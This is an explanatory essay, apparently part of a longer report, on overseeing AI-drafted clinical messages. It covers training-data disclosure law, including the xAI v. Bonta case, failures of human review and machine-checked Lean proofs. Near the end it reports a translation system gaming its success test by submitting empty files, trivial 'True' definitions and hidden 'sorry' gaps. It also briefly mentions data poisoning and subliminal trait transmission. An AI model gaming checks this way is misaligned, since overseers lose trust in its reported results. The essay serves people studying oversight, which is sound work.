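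Ai2 cautions that a match does not prove that the document caused the answer. The model may have learned the same point from paraphrases or translations, which a word-for-word search misses. The search would also find nothing useful in the owl experiment, because the student's training data never mention owls. But published data let outsiders find things that no summary would mention. *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* (Whitmer and Rashkovich, 2026) gives the example of child sexual abuse material in a dataset behind one of the first popular image generators. Outside researchers found it because they could inspect the dataset.

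Fully open models are generally less capable than the leading closed ones. A clinic that chose an open model could investigate its errors, but the model might well make more of them than a closed one would.

### How much companies disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their main model. Twenty of these indicators concern training data, including its mix of languages and subjects, which the clinic's managers want to know. The average score was 40.69. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and four others were in a middle group that averaged 36. Training data was among the most opaque topics, and no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests used to evaluate its model.

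The average had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, so transparency seems to have fallen back almost to its 2023 level. The comparison is loose because the researchers revised the indicators for the 2025 edition and added companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. They also had to collect the information themselves for six companies, whereas every company scored in 2024 had submitted a report. But some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, disclosed its computing power, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

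Companies that publish their main model's parameters tend to disclose more than companies that keep them private, but they vary widely. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged only 30. The three highest scorers mostly sell to other businesses, and may disclose more because those customers ask more questions before they buy. IBM's score is also evidence against the claim that no commercial developer can disclose without seriously harming its business, although IBM has less to lose from imitation than a company with leading models.

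### Levels of disclosure

"Transparent about data" can mean anything from a paragraph on a website to the files themselves. Shen and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the index, distinguish levels by what the provider hands over. Applied to the clinic, they look like this:

| Level | What the overseer receives | What the clinic could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Descriptions of the datasets and their supply chain: sources, size, processing, licences, who labelled the data | That the data include medical websites, and when the provider collected them |
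| Membership queries | A yes or no to whether the data contain a given document | Whether a particular outdated drug leaflet is in the data |
| Subset access | Samples, or the parts of the data that are already public | Roughly how much medical text concerns children, if the sample is large and random |
| Full access | The entire dataset for at least one component of training, validation or testing | How many documents discuss ibuprofen with blood thinners, and how many of those warn about bleeding |

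Shen and colleagues argue that current laws require documentation but promise things that only the higher levels can deliver, a mismatch they call the *specification gap*. California, for example, requires developers to state whether their datasets include personal information. For a model trained on a large part of the web, the answer is almost certainly yes. A patient who wants to know whether the data include her own posts on a health forum would need a membership query, which no current policy provides. An auditor who wants to judge whether the data represent the clinic's patients would need a large random sample or the full dataset.

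Checking whether a disclosure is true is harder still. A tester can sometimes get a model to reproduce a passage from its training data, but a failed attempt doesn't prove the passage was absent, because a model can store text that testers fail to extract. Questioning the model cannot reveal whether the people who labelled the data received the pay the provider reported. A regulator would depend on complaints from workers and suppliers for facts like that.

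A regulator that has the training files must still establish that the provider trained on them and left nothing out. Statistical tests can help with the first of these, since a model usually assigns higher probability to text it trained on. Omissions are very hard to find without knowing what to look for. It can also be unclear whether a document counts as being "in" the data, because a search for exact phrases will miss paraphrases and translations. Shen and colleagues cite an experiment in which models completed passages word for word even though a phrase-matching test did not find those passages in the training data. A provider could commit to a dataset cryptographically before training and later prove that it used only that dataset, but this is still a research problem for models of commercial size.

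### The Californian and European rules

California's Assembly Bill 2013, or AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires anyone who develops a generative AI system for public use in California, or substantially modifies one, to post a "high-level summary" of the training data on their website. The duty covers free systems and goes back to releases since 2022. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces the twelve topics that the summary must address:

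- the sources or owners of the datasets, and whether the developer bought or licensed them
- what the data are for, what kinds of data points they contain, and roughly how many
- whether they include intellectual property, personal information or aggregate information about consumers
- how and why the developer cleaned or modified them
- when the developer collected them and first used them
- whether it used synthetic data, meaning data that a machine generated

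Systems used solely for security, flying aircraft, or national defence are exempt. An early version of the bill required "a description" of the datasets. Legislators changed this to a high-level summary after opponents objected that the bill did too little to protect trade secrets.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using a template the European Commission issued in July 2025. The duty applies to new models from 2 August 2025 and to older ones from August 2027. Providers must identify large public datasets and list the web domains from which they took the most text (the top 10%, or fewer for small companies). They must also describe their licensed and user data, state which models generated any synthetic data, and explain how they handled copyright objections and illegal content.

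The European form would give the clinic more useful information. A list of domains could show whether the provider collected text from the national medicines regulator, and the names of the models that generated synthetic data are relevant to the kind of transmission that Cloud and colleagues found. AB 2013 requires only a statement that the developer used synthetic data. The clinic would not learn from either disclosure how much of the text was out of date. A collection date doesn't help much, because a page collected in 2025 may contain advice from 2009.

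The rules also differ in who enforces them. AB 2013 names no agency and sets no penalties of its own. California's attorney general would have to rely on the state's Unfair Competition Law, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Private plaintiffs would have to show that the missing disclosure itself cost them money. In the EU, the Commission has been able since August 2026 to fine providers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

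Shen and colleagues use the term *enforcement gap* for the difference between what rules require and what anyone checks. Their main example is American food labelling, which advocates of AI transparency often cite as a model. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration found that 48% of sampled products misstated their vitamin A and C content. It later stopped checking labels by random sampling, and from 1998 to 2008 it secured only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Verifying the contents of a training set is much harder than measuring vitamins. Full disclosure also gives copyright holders material for a lawsuit, so a developer might rationally prefer to risk California's small penalty. The state's Justice Department has at least requested money to monitor compliance, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026).

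Most of the summaries that companies have posted in California give little detail. OpenAI groups its data into public material, material from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and says it began collecting data around 2018. Google says in a brief statement covering all its generative services, from advertising to YouTube, that the datasets may include copyrighted material and personal information. Anthropic's summary is the most detailed of the three and describes some of its methods for acquiring and processing data. Shen and colleagues judge that none of the summaries is specific enough to protect anyone's data or change how companies train their models.

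The paper calls that last failure the *impact gap*, meaning that a company can publish accurate information without anyone behaving differently because of it. After American law required food companies to declare sesame as an allergen, more products listed sesame as an ingredient, since a company was less likely to be penalized for declaring too much than too little. Saying that datasets "may include" personal information similarly protects the developer while giving the reader almost no information. Customers may also have no alternative. If every capable model was trained on as much of the web as its developer could collect, a clinic that objects can only go without one. Shen and colleagues therefore think disclosures should serve journalists, academics and non-profits, who can interpret them for everyone else.

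### xAI v. Bonta

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, three days before AB 2013 took effect. It set out the argument for secrecy at length in xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), which asked a federal court to suspend enforcement while the case continued.

The commercial argument starts from the claim that a model is only as good as its data. Developers spend heavily to find good sources that their rivals have missed. In xAI's example, many companies training a model on law will use the courts' own websites, but one may also use a less obvious archive, or assemble a collection of legal briefs on common questions, and get a better model. If that company had to name its sources, rivals could acquire the same material without paying to discover that it was useful. They could also learn from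 the size of the datasets what they lacked, and from the cleaning methods what the company believed improved performance. A selection can be valuable even if every item in it is public, and American courts have accepted that a novel combination of public information can be a trade secret. If companies can't keep such discoveries secret, they have less reason to invest in making them.

xAI adds that consumers gain little in return. They want to know how well a model performs, which tests show directly, and xAI publishes test results. Dataset descriptions mainly help people with the expertise to build a competing model. This argument has real force for the clinic. A manager choosing between two drafting tools would learn more from how often each one misses a drug interaction than from the number of tokens behind it.

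xAI based three constitutional claims on these premises. First, it argued that trade secrets are property, as the Supreme Court recognised in 1984, so forcing a company to publish them without compensation is an unlawful taking. Second, it argued that making a company describe its datasets compels it to speak, which violates the First Amendment. Third, it argued that the law is too vague to obey because it does not define "dataset" or specify how high-level a summary may be. As a precaution, xAI posted a limited summary that it said revealed no secrets, but it feared that California would find the summary insufficient.

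Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on 4 March 2026. According to Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator*, he accepted that training datasets could in principle be trade secrets but found xAI's claims "generalized" and "abstract". xAI had not shown that its datasets differed from its competitors' in ways that deserved protection. Mondaq adds that OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted summaries without apparent difficulty, which made it harder for xAI to argue that complying would necessarily destroy trade secrets.

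On free speech, Bernal held that the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they inform people who are deciding whether to use a product. The state may compel such speech if the rule directly advances a substantial public interest and is no more extensive than necessary. He doubted that the information would be useless to every consumer. In an example close to the clinic's situation, he said that someone judging a model's reliability might want to know whether it had trained on certain medical data. But he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on this point, since further evidence might show that the summaries were of little use or that the state demanded too much. He decided only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. On vagueness, he thought the list of topics made the duty clear enough for the moment.

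xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. It wanted the judges to apply strict scrutiny, under which California would need a compelling interest and a rule closely fitted to it, and it argued that even a partial account of its sources could tip off rivals. California replied that the law calls only for factual, general descriptions and that xAI had still not identified a specific secret it would have to publish. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) summarises a brief in support of the law from that institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University. It argues for a relaxed standard of review, on the ground that accurate information about products helps people to make decisions as consumers and citizens.

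A panel of judges heard the appeal on 18 November 2026. *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reported that the judges appeared sceptical of xAI and cited recent rulings by their own court that upheld disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. But Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. According to Popular AI, the court had not published a decision by 28 November, and the duty to disclose remained in force. The appeal concerns only temporary relief, so a ruling for either side would leave the constitutional claims undecided.

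The published summaries weaken both sides' arguments. They seem to offer consumers little benefit because they lack the medical detail in the judge's example, and developers seem to face little harm because the summaries contain nothing a rival could copy. The conflict would become serious if California required enough detail to be useful.

### Disclosure to the public and disclosure to an overseer

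Developers have reasons for secrecy beyond competition. The law on training with copyrighted material is unsettled, so a detailed list of sources could be used as evidence against the company that publishes it. The data may also contain private information about people. A published list could help attackers poison the data by showing them which websites the provider collects from, so they could plant text there. The October 2025 result makes this last reason stronger, because 250 is a small number of documents to plant.

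All of these reasons count against publishing the data, but much less against showing them to a few people bound to confidentiality. The Court of Justice of the European Union took this route in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* when it required companies to show disputed trade secrets to an authority or a court. In the American copyright case *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, the court similarly issued a protective order that kept the training data from competitors but let the copyright owners inspect them. xAI cites the order as evidence that courts recognise the value of training data, while Shen and colleagues cite the case because the copyright owners were given access.

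Confidential access requires inspectors who know what to search for, and Shen and colleagues doubt that government agencies have many of them. It also doesn't contribute to the public debate that AB 2013 is supposed to inform. But it may be the most useful level of disclosure for an overseer with a specific question. The clinic's managers could ask for a contract under which the provider searches its training data on request, so they would not need the dataset itself. The provider could report, for instance, how many documents discuss ibuprofen together with blood thinners and how many of those include the warning. A single clinic probably has too little bargaining power to get such a clause, but a hospital group or a national health service might have enough.

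## How human review of generated output fails

A clinic that cannot get answers about the training data depends mainly on the nurse who reads the drafts. When a draft arrives, she has to read it, notice anything suspicious, check it, decide what to do, and sign the reply. A lapse at any step can let a harmful draft through.

### Reading a fluent draft

People often write clumsily about things they don't understand, so readers learn to read clumsy passages more carefully. A language model's wrong drafts read as smoothly as its right ones, so reviewers can't use clumsy writing as a sign of error.

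*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies, published between 2023 and 2025, of AI-drafted replies to patients. Raters often judged the drafts at least as clear and informative as clinicians' own replies, and several studies found them more empathetic. But in pilots with real patients, clinicians seldom used the drafts and nearly always had to edit the ones they did use. The drafts tended to be longer than clinicians' replies. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 portal conversations at a rural health system. The researchers conclude that physicians may spend longer editing a draft than writing the reply themselves.

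Frequent editing doesn't show that anyone checked the medical content. A nurse who shortens a draft about ibuprofen and softens its tone may well feel that she has reviewed it, even if she never opened the medication list.

She is also short of time. Suppose comparing a draft with the full record takes three and a half minutes and skimming the draft takes thirty seconds. (These figures are invented, like all the clinic's numbers in this section.) If she has two minutes per draft on average, she can compare half of them with the record and must skim the rest.

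Automation bias affects which half the nurse reads and how she reads it. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises the standard review of the bias, in which Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey (2010) compared studies from aviation, medicine and the military. They explained the bias by how people divide limited attention. People with several things to do pay less attention to whatever a machine seems to be handling, especially when their workload is heavy. On this account, the nurse is saving effort where extra effort has seldom helped, which is reasonable most of the time and need not mean she is lazy or credulous.

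The order of the work also matters. Before the clinic bought the tool, she had to open the record to write anything. Now she sees the tool's answer first and may read the record only to confirm it.

### Suspecting an error

The ibuprofen draft is missing a warning, but it contains no false sentence that would stop a reader. The nurse will miss the gap unless she remembers that ibuprofen and blood thinners are a bad combination. She keeps such knowledge fresh partly by answering patients' questions herself, and the tool has taken over that work.

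The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper about industrial plants that people still cite in debates about AI. Designers automate a task because they consider human operators unreliable, then leave the operators to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But operators who no longer do the task lose the skill to do it, and they have to take over in unusual cases, which demand more skill than the routine work did. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

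An experienced nurse can rely on what she already knows for some years. A nurse who joins the clinic after the tool arrives may never build up that knowledge, and she is also likely to trust the drafts more. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced software developers who supervise coding agents, which are AI systems that plan and write software largely on their own. These developers, too, tended to trust an agent most where they knew least. One had shipped a feature in a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He had read every line and said the lines "looked legit".

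### Checking it

A suspicion helps only if the nurse then compares the draft with something the model did not produce. The developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study often made easier checks. They read the plan an agent had written before starting and assumed that it had followed the plan. They skimmed its summary of its changes. They also took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, though some of them knew that this depends on how good the tests are, and agents write many of the tests.

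In each of these shortcuts, the developer may be comparing one piece of the agent's output with another. The nurse would do the same if she checked the draft against the tool's own summary of the patient's record. If the software had dropped the medication list, the draft and the summary would both lack the blood thinner, so comparing them would not reveal the omission.

Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers do, and interviews can't show how many errors the shortcuts let through. Not everyone took shortcuts. One developer said he approved every line because colleagues would rely on him to know what the code did. But most of the developers settled for a review that was good enough, even though they were experienced and had generous resources.

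A link to a real source should help a reviewer more than a summary does. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of aid with 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries. For each of 16 questions, the physicians first answered alone, then saw a language model's answer and the medical texts it cited. They judged whether each text supported the model's answer and could then change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of 736 decisions, 110 changed from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong.

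Most of the harm occurred when physicians found the citations convincing. When a physician had the right answer and the model had a wrong one, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought no citation supported the model's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and the experimenters did not assign supportive citations at random, so harder questions might explain some of the gap. The physicians' trust in citations was also reasonable in general, since the model was right 92.9% of the time when most raters found a supporting citation and 65.8% of the time when they didn't. So a quoted line from the record would usually help the nurse, but it could also persuade her to drop a correct suspicion.

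### Deciding what to do

Several trials have measured what happens when a clinician must follow the model or overrule it. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan for one of them, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. The team recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

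Physicians who received only unmodified advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received some advice with planted errors. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The second group's average includes three cases with no planted error. If that group did as well as the first on those cases, it scored about 62% on the three flawed ones.

The trial compared flawed advice with unflawed advice, though, and had no group without advice. Some of the gap may reflect the loss of correct advice, so the trial can't show whether these physicians would have done better without the model. It does show that 20 hours of training did not protect them from the flawed advice, even though using the tool was optional.

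Specialists who judge an image directly seem to resist wrong advice better. In a pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) counted how often experts crossed a diagnostic threshold after seeing a machine's estimate of the share of tumour cells in a sample. Wrong advice overturned a correct judgment in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%, and right advice corrected a wrong one in 29. Time pressure left the 7% unchanged but appeared to make the resulting errors larger. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a lower figure, 12 cases of harm from adopting a wrong prediction, in a trial where the model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. A pathologist has the slide in view while judging the machine's answer, so checking takes little effort, whereas the nurse has to go and look for the evidence.

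People also overrule or ignore models that are right. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave some physicians access to GPT-4 and others only conventional resources. According to the summary in *AI Consilium* (2026), access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve the physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did very well on its own. In two later trials that *AI Consilium* summarises, physicians with a model did better than physicians without one, but not reliably better than the model alone.

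A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, covering 106 experiments, also found that people working with an AI system did better on average than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. Combining people and AI tended to help when the people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. The experiments mostly predate current language models, and many had nothing to do with medicine. Still, the result suggests that the nurse adds most on questions where she is better than the model, and that a clinic should identify those questions before asking her to review everything.

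Even a nurse who has spotted the error may find it hard to reject the draft. If she discards it, she has to write the reply herself within the same two minutes. If she discards many, her queue grows and her manager may ask why she is slower than her colleagues. She probably can't stop the tool from drafting replies to painkiller questions. Approving the draft is then the easiest option every time, whatever authority the policy gives her.

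### Signing it

A reviewer's signature on a generated reply shows that she approved it, but not how closely she read it. A clinic's log may list a thousand approved messages, and a manager can't tell from it which ones she compared with the patient's record.

Software companies keep better logs, because reviewers there usually leave written comments. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of code changes they completed. By April 2026, the company labelled about 90% of changes as AI-written. The volume of changes had grown to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to review.

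The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share in which a reviewer wrote at least one comment fell from 39% to 21%, while approvals without a comment stayed at about half of all changes. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month and handled the extra load by approving twice as many without comment. Automated reviewers covered much of the rest.

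Developers had to undo a slightly smaller share of changes than before, so measured quality did not collapse. Perhaps much of the old review had been unnecessary, or the automated reviewers did the job well enough. He et al. caution that their measures would miss security holes, outages, and code that becomes hard to maintain years later. The company was also unusually favourable to AI. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes the same pressure across organisations, where tired reviewers skim changes or skip reviews. One firm, StrongDM, has gone further and instructs its agents that humans must not review the code at all, which at least avoids crediting anyone with a review that did not happen.

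In some cases, human review also changes what the law requires. Under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, an organisation that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that the text is AI-generated. This requirement doesn't apply if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it. The rule doesn't cover a private reply to one patient, but it could cover an article about vaccines on the clinic's website. Since 2025, health providers in California that use generative AI to write to patients about clinical matters have had to say so in the message, unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed it.

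Both rules make sense if review works, because the reader can then rely on a responsible person. But Article 50 does not say how thorough the review must be. If a nurse in a Californian clinic approved the ibuprofen draft after skimming it, that approval would also remove the notice that might have led the patient to ask a pharmacist.

### The arithmetic of review

Suppose 20 of 1,000 drafts are harmful. The nurse reads half of all drafts closely and skims the rest. Close reading catches 60% of the harmful drafts, and skimming catches none. She closely reads 10 harmful drafts and catches 6, so the other 14 go out to patients with her signature.

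In general:

harmful replies sent = N · p · (1 − r · c)

Here N is the number of drafts, p is the share that are harmful, r is the share of harmful drafts that the reviewer reads closely, and c is the chance that close reading catches the harm. The product r · c is the share of harmful drafts that the review stops, which is 30% in this case. That share can't be higher than either r or c. If the nurse caught the harm in every harmful draft she read closely but still had time to read only half the drafts that way, 10 harmful replies would go out. If she read every draft closely with her present skill, 8 would go out.

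The value of r can differ from the share of all drafts she reads closely. If she can tell which drafts are risky, she will closely read more than half of the harmful ones. If harmful drafts look especially routine, as advice about back pain does, she will closely read fewer than half.

Volume also affects r. If the number of drafts doubles to 2,000 and her hours stay the same, she has one minute per draft. If a skim still takes thirty seconds, she can read only one in six closely. The formula gives 2,000 × 0.02 × (1 − 1/6 × 0.6), so 36 of 40 harmful drafts go out. Her review now stops 10% of the harmful drafts instead of 30%, even though she is as careful and skilled as before.

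### Why a better model can make the reviewer worse

Now suppose the provider releases a better model that cuts the share of harmful drafts from 2% to 0.2%. If the nurse reads as carefully as before, an average of 1.4 harmful replies go out per 1,000 drafts, instead of 14.

But she is unlikely to read as closely as before. At 100 drafts a day, the old model gave her two harmful drafts daily, and she caught about three a week. With the new model, she would catch one about every 17 working days, even if her attention never slipped. Bainbridge cited vigilance studies from the 1940s which found that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people can no longer attend effectively to a display on which very little happens.

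In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues measured how rarity affects search by having people look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did. The exact figures won't carry over to a nurse reading text, but harmful drafts at one in 500 would be even rarer than the tools.

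Suppose she comes to read only a tenth of the drafts closely and catches 40% of the harmful ones among them. Her review now stops 4% of the harmful drafts, so 1.92 of the 2 go out. On these numbers, patients are still much safer than they were with the old model, despite the weaker review, because even with no review only 2 harmful replies would have gone out instead of 14.

The clinic ends up worse off if it still relies on the nurse to catch errors as well as she once did. After months without complaints, the managers might extend the tool to ten times as many messages, and about 19 harmful replies would go out. Or the provider might update the model without much notice and push the error rate back up to 2%. The nurse, now reading less carefully, would miss about 19 of the 20 harmful drafts, compared with 14 before the model improved. With a closed model, the clinic couldn't see the change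 that caused this, and her review would probably be slow to reveal it.

When the model makes fewer errors, the reviewer's own mistakes also matter more. Gaube and colleagues note that oversight can itself introduce inaccuracies, as when a hurried nurse edits a correct dose into a wrong one. Let f be the chance that the nurse turns a sound draft into a harmful reply. Her review does more good than harm only if p · r · c is greater than (1 − p) · f. With the old model, she could spoil up to 61 of every 10,000 sound drafts before her review did net harm. With the new model, the limit would be 6, even if she stayed as attentive as before.

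### Green's case against oversight mandates

A law that requires human review may itself do harm if review fails this often. The legal scholar and data scientist Ben Green argued this in 2022, after examining 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. The policies assume that people can judge an algorithm's advice, catch its errors and overrule it when they should. Green found little evidence for this assumption and a good deal against it. People defer to wrong advice, and when they overrule an algorithm, they often do so wrongly or in a biased way.

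Green's second argument is that even when the person fails, such a policy gives an agency a reason to adopt a system that would otherwise look too dangerous or unfair to use. Critics are told that a human makes the final decision. When someone is harmed, attention turns to that human, and the people who built and bought the system escape much of the blame. Gaube and colleagues partly agree, warning that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people have "the responsibility, but not the agency" to prevent harm.

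In the clinic, the provider could cite its instructions, which tell the customer to have a professional review every draft, and the managers could say that review was the nurse's job. She would then have to answer for 14 harmful replies in every thousand drafts, even though her workload made most of them nearly certain.

Green would require an agency to first justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its planned oversight works. The public could then review the proposal and reject it. This would move the main burden from the front-line reviewer to the institution, but it would not remove the human and leave the algorithm in charge.

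If the clinic would use the tool either way, even a weak review protects some patients by cutting the harmful messages from 20 to 14, and a mandate might be worth having for their sake. But if the managers would not have bought the tool without the promise of review, the fair comparison is with the replies nurses used to write unaided, and nobody in the example has counted the errors in those.

Green's evidence also comes largely from tools that make predictions, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again. A judge who doubts the score can't look up the answer on the day of the decision and can only set another guess against it. The nurse can look up whether ibuprofen interacts with a blood thinner and whether the patient takes one. Oversight has a better chance than Green's cases suggest when a task allows that kind of check. But when the nurse reviews a draft that reassures a patient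 about vague symptoms, she can't check it that way, and her position is closer to the judge's.

### Whether better-designed review reduces harm

Defenders of oversight argue that most failures occur because nobody designed the review process, and that reviewers would catch far more errors if they had enough time, proper training and real authority. Some of the evidence for this is encouraging, but it is uneven. Nearly all of it measures how reviewers perform on test cases, not whether fewer patients are harmed.

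The most direct support comes from a second trial by the team in Pakistan, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). The team gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases, each with a recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each case, a numerical rating with a coloured traffic light. The rating was the average of the scores that three language models from different families gave the recommendation. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not.

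The confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the true benefit might be small. It is also unclear how much of the gain came from better human judgment rather than from three more models' assessments. This may not matter to the clinic, because a warning light that is right more often than chance directs the nurse's close reading towards the harmful drafts, which raises r without lengthening her day. The light would fail on errors that all of the models share, and ibuprofen for back pain could be one of them. A nurse who got used to the light might also stop reading the drafts it marked green.

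Changing the order of the work may also help. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested designs that make people think before they accept a suggestion, for instance by having them decide before they see the AI's answer. People relied less on wrong suggestions than when the suggestions merely came with explanations, but they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. A clinic could require the nurse to open the medication list before the draft appears, but it should expect complaints.

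There is less evidence on training, time and authority themselves. The 20-hour course did not prevent large losses in the first Pakistani trial, although it was a course about language models, and Bainbridge would prescribe regular practice at answering patients. More time must help a nurse who otherwise could not open the patient's record, but the pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* gave way to wrong advice just as often without time pressure as with it. None of these trials varied whether the reviewer had the authority to refuse, so the argument for authority rests mainly on the point that someone who can't stop a bad reply can't prevent the harm it does.

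A clinic can test its own review without waiting for better trials by planting drafts with known errors in the nurse's queue, blocking them from ever reaching a patient, and counting how many she stops. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, by projecting images of weapons into X-rays of ordinary bags. If a model produces one harmful draft in 500, the managers would need about 25,000 real drafts to see 50 harmful ones, but they can plant 50 in a few months. If the nurse stops 15 of those 50, the true share she catches probably lies between 19% and 44%. Having planted errors to find might also keep her attention from fading. She should know that the clinic plants drafts and will use the results to set her workload, because secretly testing her alone would be another way of holding her responsible for the system.

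## Checking outputs without seeing inside the model

Planted errors show how often the nurse stops a bad draft. She would stop more if she could compare each draft with something outside the model, and she could do this without knowing how the model produced the draft. For example, a person who claims that 8,051 is the product of 83 and 97 may have calculated the factors, guessed them or copied them, but anyone can check the claim by multiplying the two numbers.

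An independent check tests an output against something the model did not produce, such as a source document, a measurement or a proof checker. It has to take less effort than doing the work again, or the overseer might as well do without the model. It also has to test the property that matters. A spelling checker is quick and independent, but it would pass the ibuprofen draft because it tests only spelling.

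The available checks, roughly from strongest to weakest, are machine-checked proof, software tests, comparison with cited sources, comparison with records or measurements, and expert judgement. The order can vary, since a measurement such as a blood test may settle a question that ten published articles leave open.

### Machine-checked proof

Mathematicians write proofs for other mathematicians, who sometimes can't check them. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* describes a proof by Tom Hales about the densest way to pack spheres, which ran to hundreds of pages and relied on long computer calculations. After years of review, a leading journal's referees could not certify all of it, so Hales looked for a way to have a computer check it.

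Lean, which Leonardo de Moura developed at Microsoft Research in 2013, is a program that checks mathematical proofs. A person or a model writes the theorem and the proof in Lean's formal language. Lean treats the theorem as a specification and the proof as a program that must meet it. A small core called the kernel checks every step and rejects the file if any step does not follow from the definitions, the axioms and earlier results. The outcome does not depend on who wrote the proof or how persuasive it sounds.

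On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, written largely by an unreleased model. The company said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it was publishing Lean versions of many of the proofs and would add more. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version.

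OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI reworked another 14 and that the company says its own audit found the problems. Lean's kernel would have rejected any step that depended on a wrong sign. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he worries about the more than half that have no Lean proof.

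The release also shows how much work a proof checker can save. One manuscript is a 199-page proof about the Riemann zeta function, which determines how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) notes that the theorem's formal statement is nine lines long and uses the definition of the function from Lean's shared library, which leaves little room for trickery. A mathematician who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can read those nine lines carefully and rely on Lean's kernel to check the proof.

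### What Lean can't verify

Somebody still has to read the nine lines, because Lean can't check whether a formal statement matches what its author meant. According to Leech and colleagues, four days after the release nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

*Beyond Correctness* (2026) describes a system for translating mathematical articles into Lean, whose developers first counted a file as a success if Lean accepted it. Lean accepted an empty file, so the developers required a definition. The system then supplied one that declared the concept to be "True". After the next fix, it wrote a correct definition but left out the theorem. Some later files stated only half of a theorem. Others contained "sorry", a keyword that makes Lean accept a gap in a proof, in a place the developers' test did not search. The developers concluded that no automatic test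 can replace a human reader for this task.

*Beyond Compilation* (2026) measured how often such mistranslations occur when a system with access to tools translates 227 university-level statements. Lean accepted 87.2% of the translations, but only 57.7% also passed a test of whether they meant the same as the original. Human reviewers confirmed that real errors made up 23.8 points of this 29.5-point gap. Newer models do better on the same test, with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each scoring 83%.

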